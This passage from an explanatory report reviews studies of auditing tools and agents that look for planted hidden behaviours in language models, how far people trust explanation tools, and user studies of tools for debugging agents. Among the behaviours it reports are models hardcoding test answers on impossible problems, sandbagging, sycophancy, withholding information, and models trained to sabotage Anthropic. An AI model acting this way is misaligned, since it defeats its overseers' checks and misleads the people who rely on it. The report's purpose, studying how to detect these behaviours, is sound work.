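One reason was that agents barely used some tools. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion, the agent never tried it. Agents also used prefilling badly, often making the target begin with words it would probably have chosen anyway. Automation helped because the agent no longer chose the prompts.

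False leads were another problem. Steering towards honesty often made the target admit to faults it didn't have, and agents spent time investigating them. Agents that read summaries of Petri's transcripts questioned the target only about a third as often as agents with ordinary chat. This helped them identify models that defer to users' mistakes (41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat), but made them worse at identifying models that withhold information to protect animals (37 of 64, compared with 60). People can follow false leads too. In a game described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), misleading but harmless quirks contributed to a human team classifying only one of five models correctly in the first round.

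Agents also misread good evidence. One set of models cheated on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents then asked generic questions about puzzles and code. Another set of models became more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Petri's summaries described this, but the agents mistook it for sycophancy.

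Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may use the tools better. A person also wouldn't necessarily have the same difficulties as an agent. Anthropic found that its own agents sometimes lost track of a long investigation in ways a human wouldn't.

### Data scientists and developers

Kaur and co-authors (2020) found that data scientists tended to over-trust and misuse tools that explain predictive models, according to *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021). *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) adds that practitioners often use such tools without fully understanding them, so its ten participants received a tutorial first. The problem seems worst with familiar tools. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) warns that people tend to take SHAP's charts at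 face value, and that data scientists accept an explanation more readily if it agrees with what they already believed about the model.

Other groups react differently. The 2021 study of trust found that explanations didn't significantly increase lay users' trust, although the users said they understood the explanations well. It also cites a study in which explanations neither improved clinicians' decisions nor stopped them from relying on flawed suggestions.

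Newer studies test tools for debugging AI agents. *AgentStepper* (2026) gave 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates recorded runs of software agents, either in an interactive debugger or as ordinary logs. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) compared a visual trace of a coding agent with the agent's own logs. *XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) tested a system that classifies a failure, draws the sequence of steps, explains the cause and recommends a fix.

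| Study and measure | Participants | With the tool | With logs or raw traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentStepper*, bugs identified | 12 | 60% | 17% |
| *From Watching to Steering*, overall accuracy | 20 | 95% | 76% |
| Joshi, accuracy on root causes | 10 developers | 89% | 42% |

The *AgentStepper* percentages come from small groups and are weak evidence that the debugger helps people find bugs. In each of the two bug-finding tasks, three of five people succeeded with the debugger and one of six with logs. The paper calls both differences statistically significant, but if the debugger made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in its favour about 20% of the time. The debugger could plausibly have helped with one of the bugs, which prevented a code change from taking effect even though the tool call reported success, because it displays the actual changes to the code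 after each call. People did only slightly better with the debugger on general questions about what an agent had done, with a median score of 67% compared with 64% for logs.

In *From Watching to Steering*, participants took an average of 44 seconds per question with the visual trace and 100 seconds with logs. Questions that people can answer this quickly are probably much easier than finding the cause of a double refund.

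Developers in Joshi's study took 3.0 minutes to understand a failure with the full system and 8.4 minutes with raw traces. When they could ask a general-purpose chatbot to explain the trace, they scored 68% on root causes, so over half of the gain in accuracy didn't require the full system. The developers' confidence rose from 3.2 to 6.1 on a seven-point scale. Joshi's classifier was wrong about 6 of the 32 failures collected for the project, but the results don't show how the developers did when it was wrong. To find out whether their confidence was justified, a study would have to include some wrong explanations and count how many participants rejected them.

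### Natural faults and repair time

Planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, readable part of a model's activations, while a fault that develops during ordinary training may be more diffuse. How a behaviour is planted also affects how easily it is found. Automated text completion identified over 80% of the behaviours that models learned from documents, probably because continuing raw text resembles how those models were trained.

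Natural faults can also be easier to find because most, like ChatGPT's goblins, don't involve concealment. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a January 2026 auditing game with two normal models and three trained to sabotage Anthropic but not to hide it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither normal model. Guessing would classify all five correctly only 3% of the time, but five models are too few to estimate how often such an audit would fail.

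The normal models in that game tested for false alarms, which AuditBench doesn't do. AuditBench's instructions tell the agent that the target has a hidden behaviour, whereas an engineer investigating a vague complaint doesn't know whether the model is at fault.

The AuditBench agent also has a different task from the invented shop's engineers. It has to discover an unknown behaviour, while the engineers already know that the shop's agent issues double refunds and want to know why. Anthropic's game is closer to their situation, because the odd habits are fairly easy to observe but it is hard to find what connects them.

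None of these studies measured how long engineers took to repair a live service. Besides finding the cause, engineers have to confirm that the fix works. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) warns that a rerun may succeed by taking a different path while the original fault remains. If a double refund recurs in a quarter of unchanged reruns, engineers would need to require 11 clean reruns in a row to keep a useless fix's chance of passing below 5%.

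Repair times are hard to study because they vary so much. Suppose two-thirds of the shop's incidents take between 0.4 and 2.7 times as long as a typical one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a tool that halves repair time, the shop would have to randomly assign about 33 incidents to engineers with the tool and 33 to engineers without it. Few companies have that many comparable incidents in a year. The shop could get enough incidents sooner by planting ordinary faults, such as a harness that drops refund confirmations, in a test copy of its system and timing how long engineers take to stop the resulting double refunds.
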